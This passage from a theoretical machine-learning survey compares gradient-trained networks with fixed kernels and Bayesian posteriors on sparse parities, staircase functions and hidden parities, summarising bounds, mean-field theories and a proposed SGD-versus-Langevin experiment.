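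The shape of the gradient noise matters more in longer runs. If the noise is nearly equal in all directions, a tempered posterior describes the steady state reasonably well. But when the noise in each weight shrinks with that weight, SGD can settle on a sparse solution that has no advantage in volume. To tell which case applies to a given network, one would have to measure how much the noise differs between directions, relative to its overall strength.

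Even with equal noise, an SGD run may never reach some regions where the posterior has mass. Larsson's limiting process cannot jump between disconnected parts of the zero set. A sampler that starts from SGD's endpoints cannot show how much posterior mass lies elsewhere. Sparse regression is small enough for a fairer test, which would start the sampler independently, give both methods the same prior and compare them at several stopping times.

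## Sparse parities and staircase functions: what trained networks learn and their kernels cannot

In sparse regression, each relevant input is correlated with the label on its own. In a parity, none is. A parity takes d input bits, each +1 or −1, and multiplies together a hidden subset S containing k of them:

χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} x_i

If the inputs are uniformly random, knowing k − 1 of the k relevant bits does not help predict the label. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess at S with all but one bit right predicts the label no better than a guess with none right.

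A small training set is nevertheless enough to determine S. There are 15,890,700 ways to choose 6 bits out of 50, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is at most about 1 in 70,000. The difficulty is finding S without trying every subset.

### One symmetry, two bounds

In a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed first-layer weights, renumbering the inputs does not change the distribution of random networks. Every six-bit parity therefore has the same prior mass. They are all different functions, so their masses add up to at most 1, and each has at most

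P(χ_S) ≤ 1/C(50,6) ≈ 6.3 × 10^-8

where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of d. The true value is probably far smaller. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that under standard architectures and initialisations, the chance that a random network is even moderately correlated with a sparse parity falls exponentially in d. Almost all the variation in a random network's output comes from the irrelevant inputs.

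The same symmetry limits fixed kernels. Given training inputs x_1, …, x_n, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the functions K(x, x_i). The labels affect only the weights in this sum, so every possible prediction lies in a space of at most n dimensions that is fixed before any labels arrive. The parities are perpendicular to one another, in the sense that the average product of two different ones is zero. In an n-dimensional space, the squared projections of perpendicular unit vectors add up to at most n, so on average a k-bit parity has at most a fraction n/C(d,k) of its squared length in the space. The infinite-width NNGP and NTK of a fully connected network treat all inputs alike, so this limit holds for every k-bit parity, averaged over random training inputs:

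expected squared error ≥ 1 − n/C(d,k)

Predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 1. With a million examples of a six-bit parity on 50 inputs, neither kernel can get below 0.93 on average, although 40 examples are enough to identify the parity. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) similarly shows that NTK regression needs on the order of d^k/ε² examples to reach error ε.

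As with Pythia, a tiny prior mass alone does not show that training departs from Bayesian sampling. The kernel bound is more informative because it applies after conditioning on the data. With far fewer than C(d,k) examples, the NNGP's posterior mean is nearly uncorrelated with the parity. If training finds the parity from that few examples, it has departed from the NNGP posterior, though not necessarily from the posterior of a finite network.

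### How gradients find the relevant bits

A gradient can reveal the subset even though no single bit is correlated with the label. The simplest example that Barak and colleagues give is one ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1, trained to increase the average product of its output and the label. The average gradient for weight i is

−E[χ_S(x) · x_i · 1(x_1 + … + x_d ≥ 0)]

The last factor is 1 when the neuron is on, which happens when at least half of the bits are +1. Since x_i² = 1, multiplying χ_S by x_i removes bit i from the parity if it belongs to S and adds it otherwise. The gradient therefore measures how strongly a majority vote correlates with a parity of k − 1 bits for a relevant weight and k + 1 bits for an irrelevant one. When k is even and small compared with d, the correlation with the shorter parity is larger. With 51 inputs and k = 6, the known formula for the majority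 function gives gradients of about 7.3 × 10^-5 for relevant weights and 0.8 × 10^-5 for irrelevant ones.

Barak and colleagues show that the gap is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. This grows more slowly than the kernel's d^k, but the advantage only appears when d is large. At d = 51 and k = 6, reducing the sampling error to the size of the gap takes about 10^8 examples, more than the 18 million parities that set the kernel's lower bound.

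Their theorem for a whole network gives an advantage over fixed features in the number of neurons, but not in the number of examples. For even k and a particular initialisation with weights of ±1, SGD on a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns any k-bit parity. The network needs a width of about k·2^k, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of d. A fixed feature map with bounded outputs and bounded weights on top would need on the order of C(d,k) features to fit every k-bit parity. But each SGD batch must contain at least on the order of d^k log d examples, which is no fewer than a kernel needs.

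To explain why the loss drops so late, Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network. It divides the inputs into k blocks with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. The average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal and their common value w follows

dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 4 the solution is w = 1/√(1 − 2t). The relevant weights grow at an increasing rate from the start, but the irrelevant bits dominate each block's sum until w is large. The table shows this for four blocks of 101 inputs.

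| Share of the time to zero error | Relevant weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 1.41 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 3.16 | 49.8% |
| 96% | 4.99 | 48.9% |
| 99% | 9.95 | 42.0% |
| 99.9% | 30.15 | 0.4% |

Standard networks showed similar plateaus in experiments with 10 to 30 inputs and parities of 2 to 4 bits. Barak and colleagues gave each run fresh examples at every step and varied the architecture, batch size, loss and initialisation. Every combination had at least one learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps. For larger d, learning time grew faster than the power law that fits small problems.

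SGD seems to progress steadily towards the right subset rather than search at random until it finds it. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and little on which examples followed. During the plateau, the loss barely moved, but the largest change in any weight since initialisation grew steadily.

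### Separations that start from a small correlation

Uniform inputs are the hardest case for gradient training, which, like kernel methods, fails on them when k is large. The strongest proofs that training outperforms kernels therefore use inputs whose relevant bits have some correlation with the label.

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) draw half of the examples uniformly. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability. For odd k, the label in that half equals each relevant bit, so each relevant bit has a correlation of 1/2 with the label over all examples. After one gradient step, some neurons depend almost entirely on the sum of the relevant bits, and a linear combination of such neurons gives the parity. They prove that gradient descent reaches a small error for k up to order d^(1/10), using a number of neurons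 polynomial in k.

A linear method cannot do this with any fixed features of reasonable size. Given N features with values between −1 and 1, and a weight vector of length at most B, its average hinge loss on at least one of the parities is

loss ≥ 1/2 − √N · B / (2^k √2)

provided that k is at most d/16. Either N or B must therefore grow exponentially with k. (Predicting 0 everywhere gives a loss of 1. The bound is only 1/2 because a linear predictor can handle the half of the data in which the relevant bits are equal.) The theorem about networks uses exact average gradients, as if the training set were infinite. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that these inputs already make some neurons good enough after one step, and studies a more general setting in which the features need a second step to improve.

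Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, show that gradient descent can learn a parity of k bits when each relevant bit is only slightly correlated with the label. They mix uniform inputs with a small fraction α of biased ones, in which each bit averages 1/2. A relevant bit then has a correlation of α/2^(k−1) with the label, four times that of an irrelevant bit. Their specially built network acts as a linear predictor while its weights are small, and outputs the parity of the bits whose weights have passed a threshold. A single gradient step moves the weights of exactly the relevant bits past the threshold, and the error drops to zero. When k is about log d, no kernel with a polynomial number of features can guarantee more than a slight improvement over predicting 0, and a smaller α can reduce that improvement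 to any chosen power of 1/d. In simulations, an ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden units also learned a seven-bit parity on 128-bit inputs from this mixture.

Malach and colleagues also prove that the tangent kernel must have some advantage over predicting 0 whenever gradient descent succeeds from a network that initially outputs 0. Suppose training reliably succeeds even if each gradient estimate is off by up to τ. The initial gradient must then be larger than τ, because otherwise an estimate of zero would be within the permitted error and training might never leave its starting point. A short step along this gradient with the tangent kernel lowers the squared loss by at least τ²/(2C²), where C bounds the size of the outputs and gradients. The kernel and the network therefore start from the same gradient, and the network's advantage comes from using it to change its features. The guarantee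 fails if the network's initial output is not close to zero.

For continuous inputs, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, show that one step can find several relevant directions at once. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions. Training has three parts:

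1. Remove the best constant and linear fit from the labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay strong enough to cancel the initial weights. Only the gradient remains.
3. Draw new biases and train only the output layer.

After the linear part is gone, the leading term in each neuron's gradient is proportional to Hw, where w is the neuron's initial weight vector and H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. Since the target varies only in the relevant directions, Hw lies in the space they span. The output layer then has to fit a polynomial in r variables instead of d. This takes on the order of d²r + dr^p examples, compared with d^p for a kernel. Ignoring constants, that is about two million examples instead of 10^18 when d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 6. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) also studies a single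 gradient step.

The proof requires H to have rank r, so that the first step reveals every relevant direction. The product x_1x_2 meets this condition, but x_1x_2x_3 does not, because its nonzero second derivatives are x_1, x_2 and x_3, which all average to zero. H is therefore zero, and the first step gives no information about the relevant directions. Damian and colleagues argue heuristically that, without the rank condition, some polynomials of degree p take at least d^(p/2) examples to learn with any gradient-based training of a reasonably sized network.

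### Staircases: each learned bit exposes the next

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets on uniformly random bits:

x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 and x_1x_2x_3

The staircase and the parity both depend on three hidden bits of a d-bit input, and any linear method on fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either one. But a trained network can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to d.

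The reason is visible in the early growth of a single hidden unit. Let its input weights w start at zero, and let its activation σ be smooth. While the network's output is still small, gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to E[f(x) σ'(w·x) x_i], where f is the target. Expanding σ' in powers of w·x, and setting σ's derivatives at zero and the unit's output weight to 1 for simplicity, gives for the staircase, to leading order,

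dw_1/dt = 1, dw_2/dt = w_1, dw_3/dt = w_1w_2

At the start, only x_1 is correlated with the target. The term x_1x_2 contributes nothing to w_2 until w_1 has grown, because the average of x_1 is zero. Once w_1 grows, the unit's slope σ'(w·x) varies with x_1, so the gradient for w_2 includes the correlation between the target and x_1x_2. The weights grow as w_1 = t, w_2 = t²/2 and w_3 = t⁴/8. These equations do not depend on the number of inputs d.

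For x_1x_2x_3 alone, the leading terms are

dw_1/dt = w_2w_3, dw_2/dt = w_1w_3, dw_3/dt = w_1w_2

When the target is the product alone, weights that start at zero never move. Random initial weights have a typical size of 1/√d, which produces a signal of order 1/d. The noise from a single example is of order 1, so detecting that signal takes about d² examples. With d = 1,000 inputs, and ignoring constants, the product alone takes a million examples, compared with a thousand for the staircase.

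The prior does not reflect this difference. The sign of the staircase is a classifier that outputs x_1 when x_2 = 1 and −x_1x_3 when x_2 = −1. Each ordered choice of three bits gives a different classifier, so by the symmetry argument each has a prior mass of at most 1/(d(d−1)(d−2)), or about 10^-9 for 1,000 inputs. The corresponding bound for x_1x_2x_3 is six times higher. These are only upper bounds, but they show that gradient training can efficiently learn a function with very little prior mass if the function breaks into steps that each give a clear signal.

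Abbe and colleagues generalise this to the merged-staircase property. A target has the property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. They prove that wide two-layer networks, under a particular scaling and with small random initial weights, can learn a target from order d examples only if it has this property. For instance, x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 lacks it. The gradients for this target are symmetric in w_2 and w_3, and both weights start at zero in the limit of large d, so they stay equal. Their rate of change is then proportional to their shared value, so they stay at zero.

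The property is also nearly sufficient, because it guarantees learning for almost every choice of coefficients. An exception is x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4, which stays the same when 1 is exchanged with 2 and 3 with 4. The weights for x_1 and x_2 then stay equal, as do those for x_3 and x_4, so the network cannot learn which bits are multiplied together. The proofs assume the first layer is trained before the second, but when both were trained together in a simulation on a four-step staircase with 100 inputs, the network also learned the terms in order of increasing degree.

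A later paper by the same team, *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), covers targets that add several new variables at once. They define a target's leap as the largest number of new variables that any term adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1, x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 has leap 2, and a k-bit parity has leap k. They conjecture that SGD's computing time is of order d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors, and prove a version for some functions of Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs. In their analysis, training moves from one plateau to the next as it finds each new group of variables.

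*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) restates the conjecture for parities as d^max(k−1, 1) online gradient steps. The two rates agree if each step takes on the order of d operations. The paper also gives an example of changing the task to lower the leap, in which revealing one relevant bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one that can be learned from about as many examples as there are input bits. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to hierarchical staircases, in which each new term combines a limited number of earlier terms with a few new variables. Some merged staircases don't fit this stricter definition, because one of their terms may combine many earlier ones.

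### Infinite width without fixed features

The networks in the merged-staircase theorem can be infinitely wide, so width alone does not explain why the NNGP and the NTK fail on these targets. What matters is how the output scales with width. Abbe and colleagues use the mean-field scaling, which averages over the N hidden units:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x)

Each unit contributes only 1/N of the output, so the output changes noticeably only if the average change per unit does not shrink with N. Under the standard scaling, an average change of order 1/√N is enough. If the target depends on a fixed number of bits and d is large, the equations for the distribution of the weights simplify and no longer involve d.

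Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) finds a scaling with a similar effect for deep networks. In the standard parametrisation, a learning rate large enough to change the features of a network of width n makes its outputs grow like √n after a single step. Yang and Hu divide the output by √n and keep the learning rate constant as the width grows, so the outputs stay bounded while the features change. Rescaling the first layer as well lets every layer learn features. They call this the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, because each weight matrix changes as much as it can without making the activations or outputs diverge. Even at infinite width, the features change after one step of SGD. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) studies a deep version of the mean-field scaling, in which the signals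 in all layers after the first vanish at initialisation. Under suitable conditions, every layer still learns features after the first gradient step.

The argument about Peleg and Hein's initial weight scales also applies to output scaling. In a classifier with one hidden layer, dividing the output by N instead of √N never changes the output's sign, so the posterior over labels is the same for a given distribution of weights. Gradient training can keep the features fixed under one scaling and change them under the other. If the labels on new inputs then differ, at least one of the two training methods has departed from the posterior.

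### When fixed kernels keep up

Although fixed features are weak on parities, kernels often do reasonably well on real data. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) cite several studies in which kernels replaced trained networks with little loss of accuracy. In their own test on Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training images, a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units and the corresponding kernels had comparable accuracies.

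Their explanation is that in such data the directions that matter for the label are also the directions in which the inputs vary most. In their model, the label depends on d_0 of the d input directions, and the inputs vary r times as much in those directions as in the rest. A kernel then behaves as if the inputs had an effective dimension of

d_eff = max(d_0, d/r²)

and needs roughly d_eff^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ. For d = 1,024, d_0 = 16 and a polynomial of degree 4, that is about 10^12 examples if the inputs vary equally in all directions, but only about 65,000 if r is at least 8. In the latter case, the kernel does as well as if it had been told the relevant directions, so feature learning has little left to add. Uniform bits have no such favoured directions, which is why parities are so hard for a kernel.

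Ghorbani and colleagues prove the kernel part of this comparison for finite training sets. For networks, they prove only that a good approximation exists, not that training finds it, but their experiments support the prediction about training. When they added noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and test sets, the inputs varied more evenly and the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's. In another test, they replaced the coarse structure of CIFAR-10 images with noise, so that the label depended more on fine detail. A small convolutional network and its tangent kernel did about equally well on the original images, but the kernel's accuracy fell faster as the noise increased.

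However, kernels do not match the best networks on CIFAR-10. Damian and colleagues cite a comparison in which a tangent kernel's test accuracy was more than 20% below that of a deep network trained with SGD and state-of-the-art regularisation. Part of that gap may come from the regularisation rather than from feature learning. In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, networks beat the kernel on a four-bit parity with 30 inputs but not on a control target. This fits the paper's prediction that a gap appears only when a target is complex for the kernel but simple for a network.

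The proofs concern targets chosen to be hard for kernels, so they don't show how often real tasks contain such structure. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe models whose labels depend on a few directions as solvable cases that help build intuition. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small, handcrafted cases.

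The objection also weakens the evidence that SGD behaves like a posterior sampler. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the NNGP mainly on images of digits and clothing. Ghorbani and colleagues found that kernels do about as well as a trained network on Fashion-MNIST, so we should expect SGD and the NNGP to agree closely there even if they differ widely on other targets. Repeating Mingard and colleagues' comparison on the noisy clothing images would be a harder test. If feature learning causes the difference in accuracy there, SGD should often find functions that are very improbable under the NNGP posterior.

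## Finite Bayesian networks that learn features without gradient descent

The posterior of a finite network can adapt its features to the task, so a network trained by SGD can beat the NNGP while still behaving like a sample from that posterior. Even a large gap between SGD and the NNGP on such images would therefore leave open whether SGD departs from Bayesian sampling.

### When labels change the features

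Hron and colleagues proved that the hidden weights keep their prior distribution when the dataset is fixed, the width n goes to infinity and the output is divided by the standard √n. The theorem no longer applies if the amount of data grows with the width, or if the output is divided by n instead. Dividing by n makes a typical random network output values close to zero, so only very unusual networks fit the labels.

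Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, describe these unusual networks with large-deviation theory, which measures how fast the probability of a rare event shrinks. At the smaller output scale, the probability that a random network computes h on a given set of inputs is roughly exp(−nI(h)) for some cost I(h). They also raise the likelihood to the power n, since a fixed amount of evidence could not compete with a cost that grows with n. The posterior then concentrates on the predictor h and the last-layer kernel κ that minimise

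½ Σ (h(x_i) − y_i)² + ½‖h‖²_κ + I(κ)

The first term is the training error. The second is the penalty for producing h from features with kernel κ, and the third is the rarity of that kernel among random networks. NNGP theory fixes κ at its most common value, κ_0, where I is smallest. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the most probable kernel under the posterior differs from κ_0 unless all the training labels are zero. Intuitively, a small move away from κ_0 barely increases I, while the fit improves in proportion to the move.

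The effect appears with one training input and linear hidden units of unit variance. In this case κ is an average of squared Gaussian numbers, and its rarity term is ½(κ − 1 − ln κ). For a label of 1, the minimum shifts from κ = 1 to κ ≈ 1.25, which raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.55.

In experiments with one hidden layer, the theory accurately described networks of moderate width. But the result depends on the output scale and the strengthened likelihood. With the standard scale and an ordinary likelihood, the infinite-width limit is still the NNGP.

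### A mean-field theory of the posterior on parities

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, study networks of finite width on the sparse parities that defeat fixed kernels. Their network has N hidden ReLU units without biases, each with input weights w and an output weight a, and divides its output by N^γ. Setting γ = 1/2 gives the standard scaling. They sample the weights by Langevin dynamics with weight decay, whose long-run distribution is the Gaussian prior times

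exp(−(1/(2κ²P)) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)²)

P is the number of examples, and κ is now the noise level, not a kernel. The sum is divided by P, so the posterior is far from one restricted to exact fits. At κ = 0.05 and P = 1,000, the likelihood assigns each label a noise variance of 2.5, although the labels are exact and equal to ±1. At this κ, predicting 0 everywhere lowers the log-likelihood by 200 relative to an exact fit, whatever P is. Extra examples help by weakening the chance correlations that let wrong functions fit the sample.

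Expanding the squared error gives three terms that depend on the units. One favours units that correlate with the labels, another penalises large activations, and the third couples every pair of units, because two units that contribute the same thing to the output are partly redundant. This coupling makes the exact posterior intractable. Mean-field theory, a standard approximation from physics, replaces the coupling with the average effect of all the other units, so each unit becomes an independent draw from one shared distribution.

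That distribution has to be self-consistent. Let m be the coefficient of the target parity in the network's average output, so m = 0 means that nothing has been learned and m = 1 means that the parity is fully present. The other units leave an error of 1 − m, and this error pulls each unit towards the parity. The resulting units must in turn produce the m that was assumed at the start:

m = (1 − m) · (N^(1−2γ)/κ²) · ⟨ J(w)² / (1/σ_a² + Σ(w)/(κ²N^(2γ))) ⟩

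J(w) is the average product of the unit's activation and the parity, Σ(w) is the unit's mean squared activation, and σ_a² is the prior variance of the output weights. The angle brackets denote an average over the shared distribution of w, which depends on m. One solves the equation by guessing m, computing the distribution, updating m and repeating.

At infinite width and γ = 1/2, the pull on each unit vanishes and w keeps its prior distribution. The equation then reduces to kernel regression, with m = λ/(λ + κ²/σ_a²), where λ is the average of J² under the prior. m rises smoothly as the noise falls.

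At finite width, the reward for aligning with the parity competes with the prior's penalty on large weights. Above a critical noise level κ_c, the penalty outweighs the reward and m stays at zero. Below κ_c, the most probable weights move away from zero along the relevant inputs. Göring and colleagues derive a formula for κ_c, assuming unlimited data and a sharply peaked distribution of w. For a four-bit parity on 35 inputs with 512 units, unit prior variances and γ = 1/2, it gives κ_c ≈ 0.03. In this formula, κ_c² falls in proportion to 1/√N as the width grows, so at any fixed noise level a wide enough network does not learn features, in agreement with the NNGP limit.

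A similar transition occurs as the number of examples, P, increases. In networks sampled by Langevin dynamics on this task, units did not specialise at P = 100 but clearly did at P = 1,000. At P = 1,000, the symmetry bound on kernels implies that the NNGP's average squared error is above 0.98.

### Why the plain theory learns too slowly

The mean-field theory roughly predicts where learning starts but greatly underestimates how much the network improves afterwards. With the values above and κ² at half its critical level, the formula gives m ≈ 0.46, which leaves more than half of the parity unlearned. All the units respond to the same remaining error, so as it shrinks, the signal driving each of them weakens at the same time.

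In the sampled network, by contrast, only 9 of the 512 units became strongly correlated with the parity, and their weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than on the other 31. Göring and colleagues attribute this to self-reinforcing input selection. A unit that happens to align slightly better receives larger updates, which improve its alignment further. This reduces the error signal to the other units, and weight decay then keeps those units small. A theory that draws every unit from the same average environment suppresses this competition.

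They restore the effect without restoring the coupling between units. In the extended theory, each input j has its own adjustable precision ρ_j, which sets the strength of the penalty on weights from that input. When the width is large compared with a prior parameter, the update is approximately

ρ_j = 1/⟨w_j²⟩

All the precisions start at about 35, the number of inputs. If the mean squared weight on a relevant input doubles, its penalty halves, which lets the weight grow further. Weights on irrelevant inputs stay small, so their penalty remains strong. This method is called automatic relevance determination. With it, the theory closely matched the test error of the sampled networks across a range of noise levels and dataset sizes, and reproduced a region in which moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed.

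Göring and colleagues prove that the critical κ² falls as 1/√d in the plain theory, where d is the number of inputs, and does not depend on d in the extended theory. The proof assumes unlimited data, a small initial difference between relevant and irrelevant weights, and a modified prior. The sampled network keeps a fixed Gaussian prior, whose penalty on each weight grows with d, so the theorem does not show that the critical κ² is independent of d for the real posterior.

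These experiments are also limited as evidence about the posterior, because Langevin dynamics follows gradients too, and a run that finds the parity represents the posterior only if it has reached equilibrium. The results closely match a theory of the equilibrium, which suggests that the runs reached it, but getting that match required changing the prior. The finite posterior itself still likely learns sparse parities from far fewer examples than the NNGP.

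### Changed features, unchanged predictions

Feature learning in a posterior does not always improve its average prediction. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (Corti, Pacelli and colleagues, 2025) examines networks with one hidden layer and the standard output scale in the proportional regime, where the width and the number of examples grow together. The posterior's predictions still follow a Gaussian process, with the NNGP kernel multiplied by a single number that depends on the data.

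The hidden layer nevertheless changes. The similarity between the features of any two examples shifts only by order one over the width. But the distance between the average features of two classes sums these shifts over all pairs of examples, and the total stays finite. On photographs of aeroplanes and cars, this distance peaked at an intermediate temperature, and the peak almost vanished when the labels were random. The input weights also became correlated in a way that depended on the data.

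Multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect on the average prediction as changing the temperature, and at zero temperature it has no effect. The predictions also stay in the same n-dimensional space, so the lower bounds for kernels on parities still apply. A rescaled kernel therefore does not describe Göring and colleagues' parity results, although their ratio of 1,000 examples to 512 units is typical of the proportional regime. They note that a rescaled kernel matched experiments on digits and photographs, where researchers do not expect fully connected networks to learn strong representations. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, distinguish theories that only rescale the kernel from more flexible ones that let it adapt to the target, and derive the connection between them.

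When a network's outputs are divided by its width, its features can change a lot while the average prediction stays the same. van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) prove this for linear networks in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*. They scale down the temperature and the prior variance of the output weights as the network and dataset grow. The last hidden layer then encodes the class labels strongly, yet the posterior mean equals the Gaussian process's. On three classes of handwritten digits, the error still fell, entirely because individual posterior samples varied less around the mean.

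This reduced scatter affects selection ratios even when the mean is unchanged, because a function close to the mean can be common under the finite posterior and rare under the Gaussian process. In nonlinear networks, the arrangement of features depends on the activation function. Many units represent each class pattern in sigmoidal networks, while only a few do in ReLU networks, much like the 9 out of 512 units on the parity task.

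### Features learned one at a time

Other work studies what the best possible learner could recover. A "teacher" network with random weights labels the data, and the learner knows the teacher's architecture and the distribution its weights were drawn from. The posterior mean is then Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest average squared error of any predictor.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, with about as many examples as weights. When data are scarce, the posterior captures only nonlinear combinations of the teacher's weights. With more data, the network's hidden units begin to align with individual teacher units, starting with those that have the largest output weights. If all the output weights are equal, nearly all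 the units align at a single transition.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derive a condition for each unit. With n examples, unit i of the teacher is recoverable only if

(n/d) · v_i² / (Δ + ε) > λ

where v_i is its output weight, Δ is the variance of the label noise, ε is the learner's error and λ depends on the activation. Units that the learner has not yet recovered contribute to ε and so act as extra noise. As n grows, the units cross the threshold in order of strength, and the alignment of each one jumps from zero to a positive value. These jumps require a condition on the activation that all odd functions meet, including tanh. In the single-unit version of the problem, ReLU has no threshold.

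If the output weights fall as v_i ∝ i^(−β) with β > 1/2, the number of recoverable units k_c grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)) and the error is of order k_c·d/n. For β = 1, quadrupling the data doubles k_c and halves the error. Once the learner has recovered every unit, the error falls as 1/n.

Students trained with Adam followed nearly the same power laws when their width was close to k_c. The teacher had 100 hidden units and 200 inputs, and with large datasets about 5% of its weakest units remained unlearned. With smaller datasets, students as wide as the teacher did worse than narrower ones because they overfitted directions that the data could not determine. The Bayes-optimal learner avoids this overfitting even though it has the teacher's full width.

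The comparison behind this apparent difference between Adam and a finite posterior on the same task favours the posterior, because the posterior's curve shows the error of an average over many networks, while a trained student is a single network. In the Bayes-optimal setting, the teacher has the same distribution as a posterior draw, so the squared error of a single draw is on average exactly twice that of the posterior mean. Only a gap larger than a factor of two would be evidence that Adam's typical error differs from that of a single posterior draw.

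Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is heuristic. They checked it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs that started from the recoverable teacher units, which tests the predicted alignment but not whether a sampler would find those units without that start. Barbier and colleagues found that both Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could take time exponential in d to reach the aligned solution for some targets. In both analyses the teacher is a typical draw from the learner's prior, so neither tests functions that are unusually rare under it.

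### Which separations survive

The lower bounds for parities and staircases separate trained networks from methods with fixed features, including the NNGP. They do not extend to the posterior of a finite network, whose features can depend on the labels. The functions that Mingard and colleagues found with SGD but not in NNGP samples also do not clearly separate SGD from Bayesian sampling, since samples from their finite networks' own posterior might include them.

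Three results hold for the finite posterior because they don't depend on the Gaussian limit: Peleg and Hein's comparison on LeNets, Pakman and colleagues' counts for binary networks, and Vardi and Shamir's result for a single neuron, where the differences are small.

The proof for matrix factorisation relies on the wide Gaussian limit, but guess-and-check on small matrices showed the same decline with width. The unequal starting scales are still a caveat.

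The question is open for staircases. Each easy term guides gradient training towards the next. Helias and colleagues point out that theories of the final equilibrium cannot describe effects that depend on the course of learning, such as the effects of a curriculum. But the easy terms might also help the finite posterior, by favouring units that already respond to some of the relevant inputs.

### Comparing SGD with the finite posterior directly

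Langevin sampling makes a controlled comparison possible. As *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) explains, its discrete version without an acceptance test is the same as plain SGD except for the noise, which is independent and Gaussian instead of coming from mini-batches. An experiment on the four-bit parity with 35 inputs and 512 units could proceed as follows:

1. Use the same architecture, output scale and squared-error loss throughout, and draw the initial weights for SGD from the sampler's prior.
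2. Run the Langevin sampler both from random weights and from weights that already compute the parity. If the two sets of runs do not settle at the same frequencies, they have not reached equilibrium and cannot stand in for the posterior.
3. Train with SGD, first with the sampler's weight decay and a matching overall noise strength, then without weight decay.
4. At several dataset sizes between 100 and 10,000, compare single SGD runs with single posterior draws at equal training error. Record how often each gives the parity's labels on a fixed test set.

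The ratio of the two frequencies in the last step estimates the parity's selection ratio under this tempered posterior. If this ratio stays near 1 as both methods pass through the transition, SGD's advantage over the kernel on this task is not evidence against Bayesian sampling. If SGD finds the parity at dataset sizes where equilibrated samplers rarely do, gradient training favours a function that is improbable under the finite network's posterior. Ordinary SGD uses the prior only for its starting point, so adding weight decay separates the effect of the noise from that of the prior.

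Repeating the experiment with a four-step staircase would test whether a sequence of easy terms helps SGD more than it helps the sampler. The starting points in the second step matter most for the parity, because a sampler that starts from random weights may not find the solution even if the posterior strongly favours it.

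## Hidden parities: functions a posterior sampler identifies and gradients miss

Gradient training can find a parity of a few bits. If the hidden subset may contain any number of the n input bits, a few dozen examples still determine it, so the posterior favours the parity on that subset. But the gradient hardly depends on which subset it is, so training rarely finds that parity.

There are 2^n parities on n bits, one for each subset. As with sparse parities, each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so the expected number that still fit after m examples is

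(2^n − 1) · 2^(−m) ≈ 2^(n−m)

For n = 30 and m = 40, this is about 0.001. A sampler whose prior is uniform over the parities would almost always return the right one.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed why gradients struggle with the same problem. Let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, let g(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and let h be the target parity. With squared error, the gradient of the loss, averaged over all inputs, is

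∇F_h(w) = E[p_w(x) g(x)] − E[h(x) g(x)]

Only the second term depends on the target. For each weight j, it is the correlation between h and the function g_j. As in the bound on fixed kernels, the squared correlations with all 2^n perpendicular parities have a limited sum, here the mean square of g_j. Their average is therefore at most 2^(−n) times that. Adding up the weights gives a bound on how much the gradient varies between targets:

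Var_h ∇F_h(w) ≤ G(w)² / 2^n

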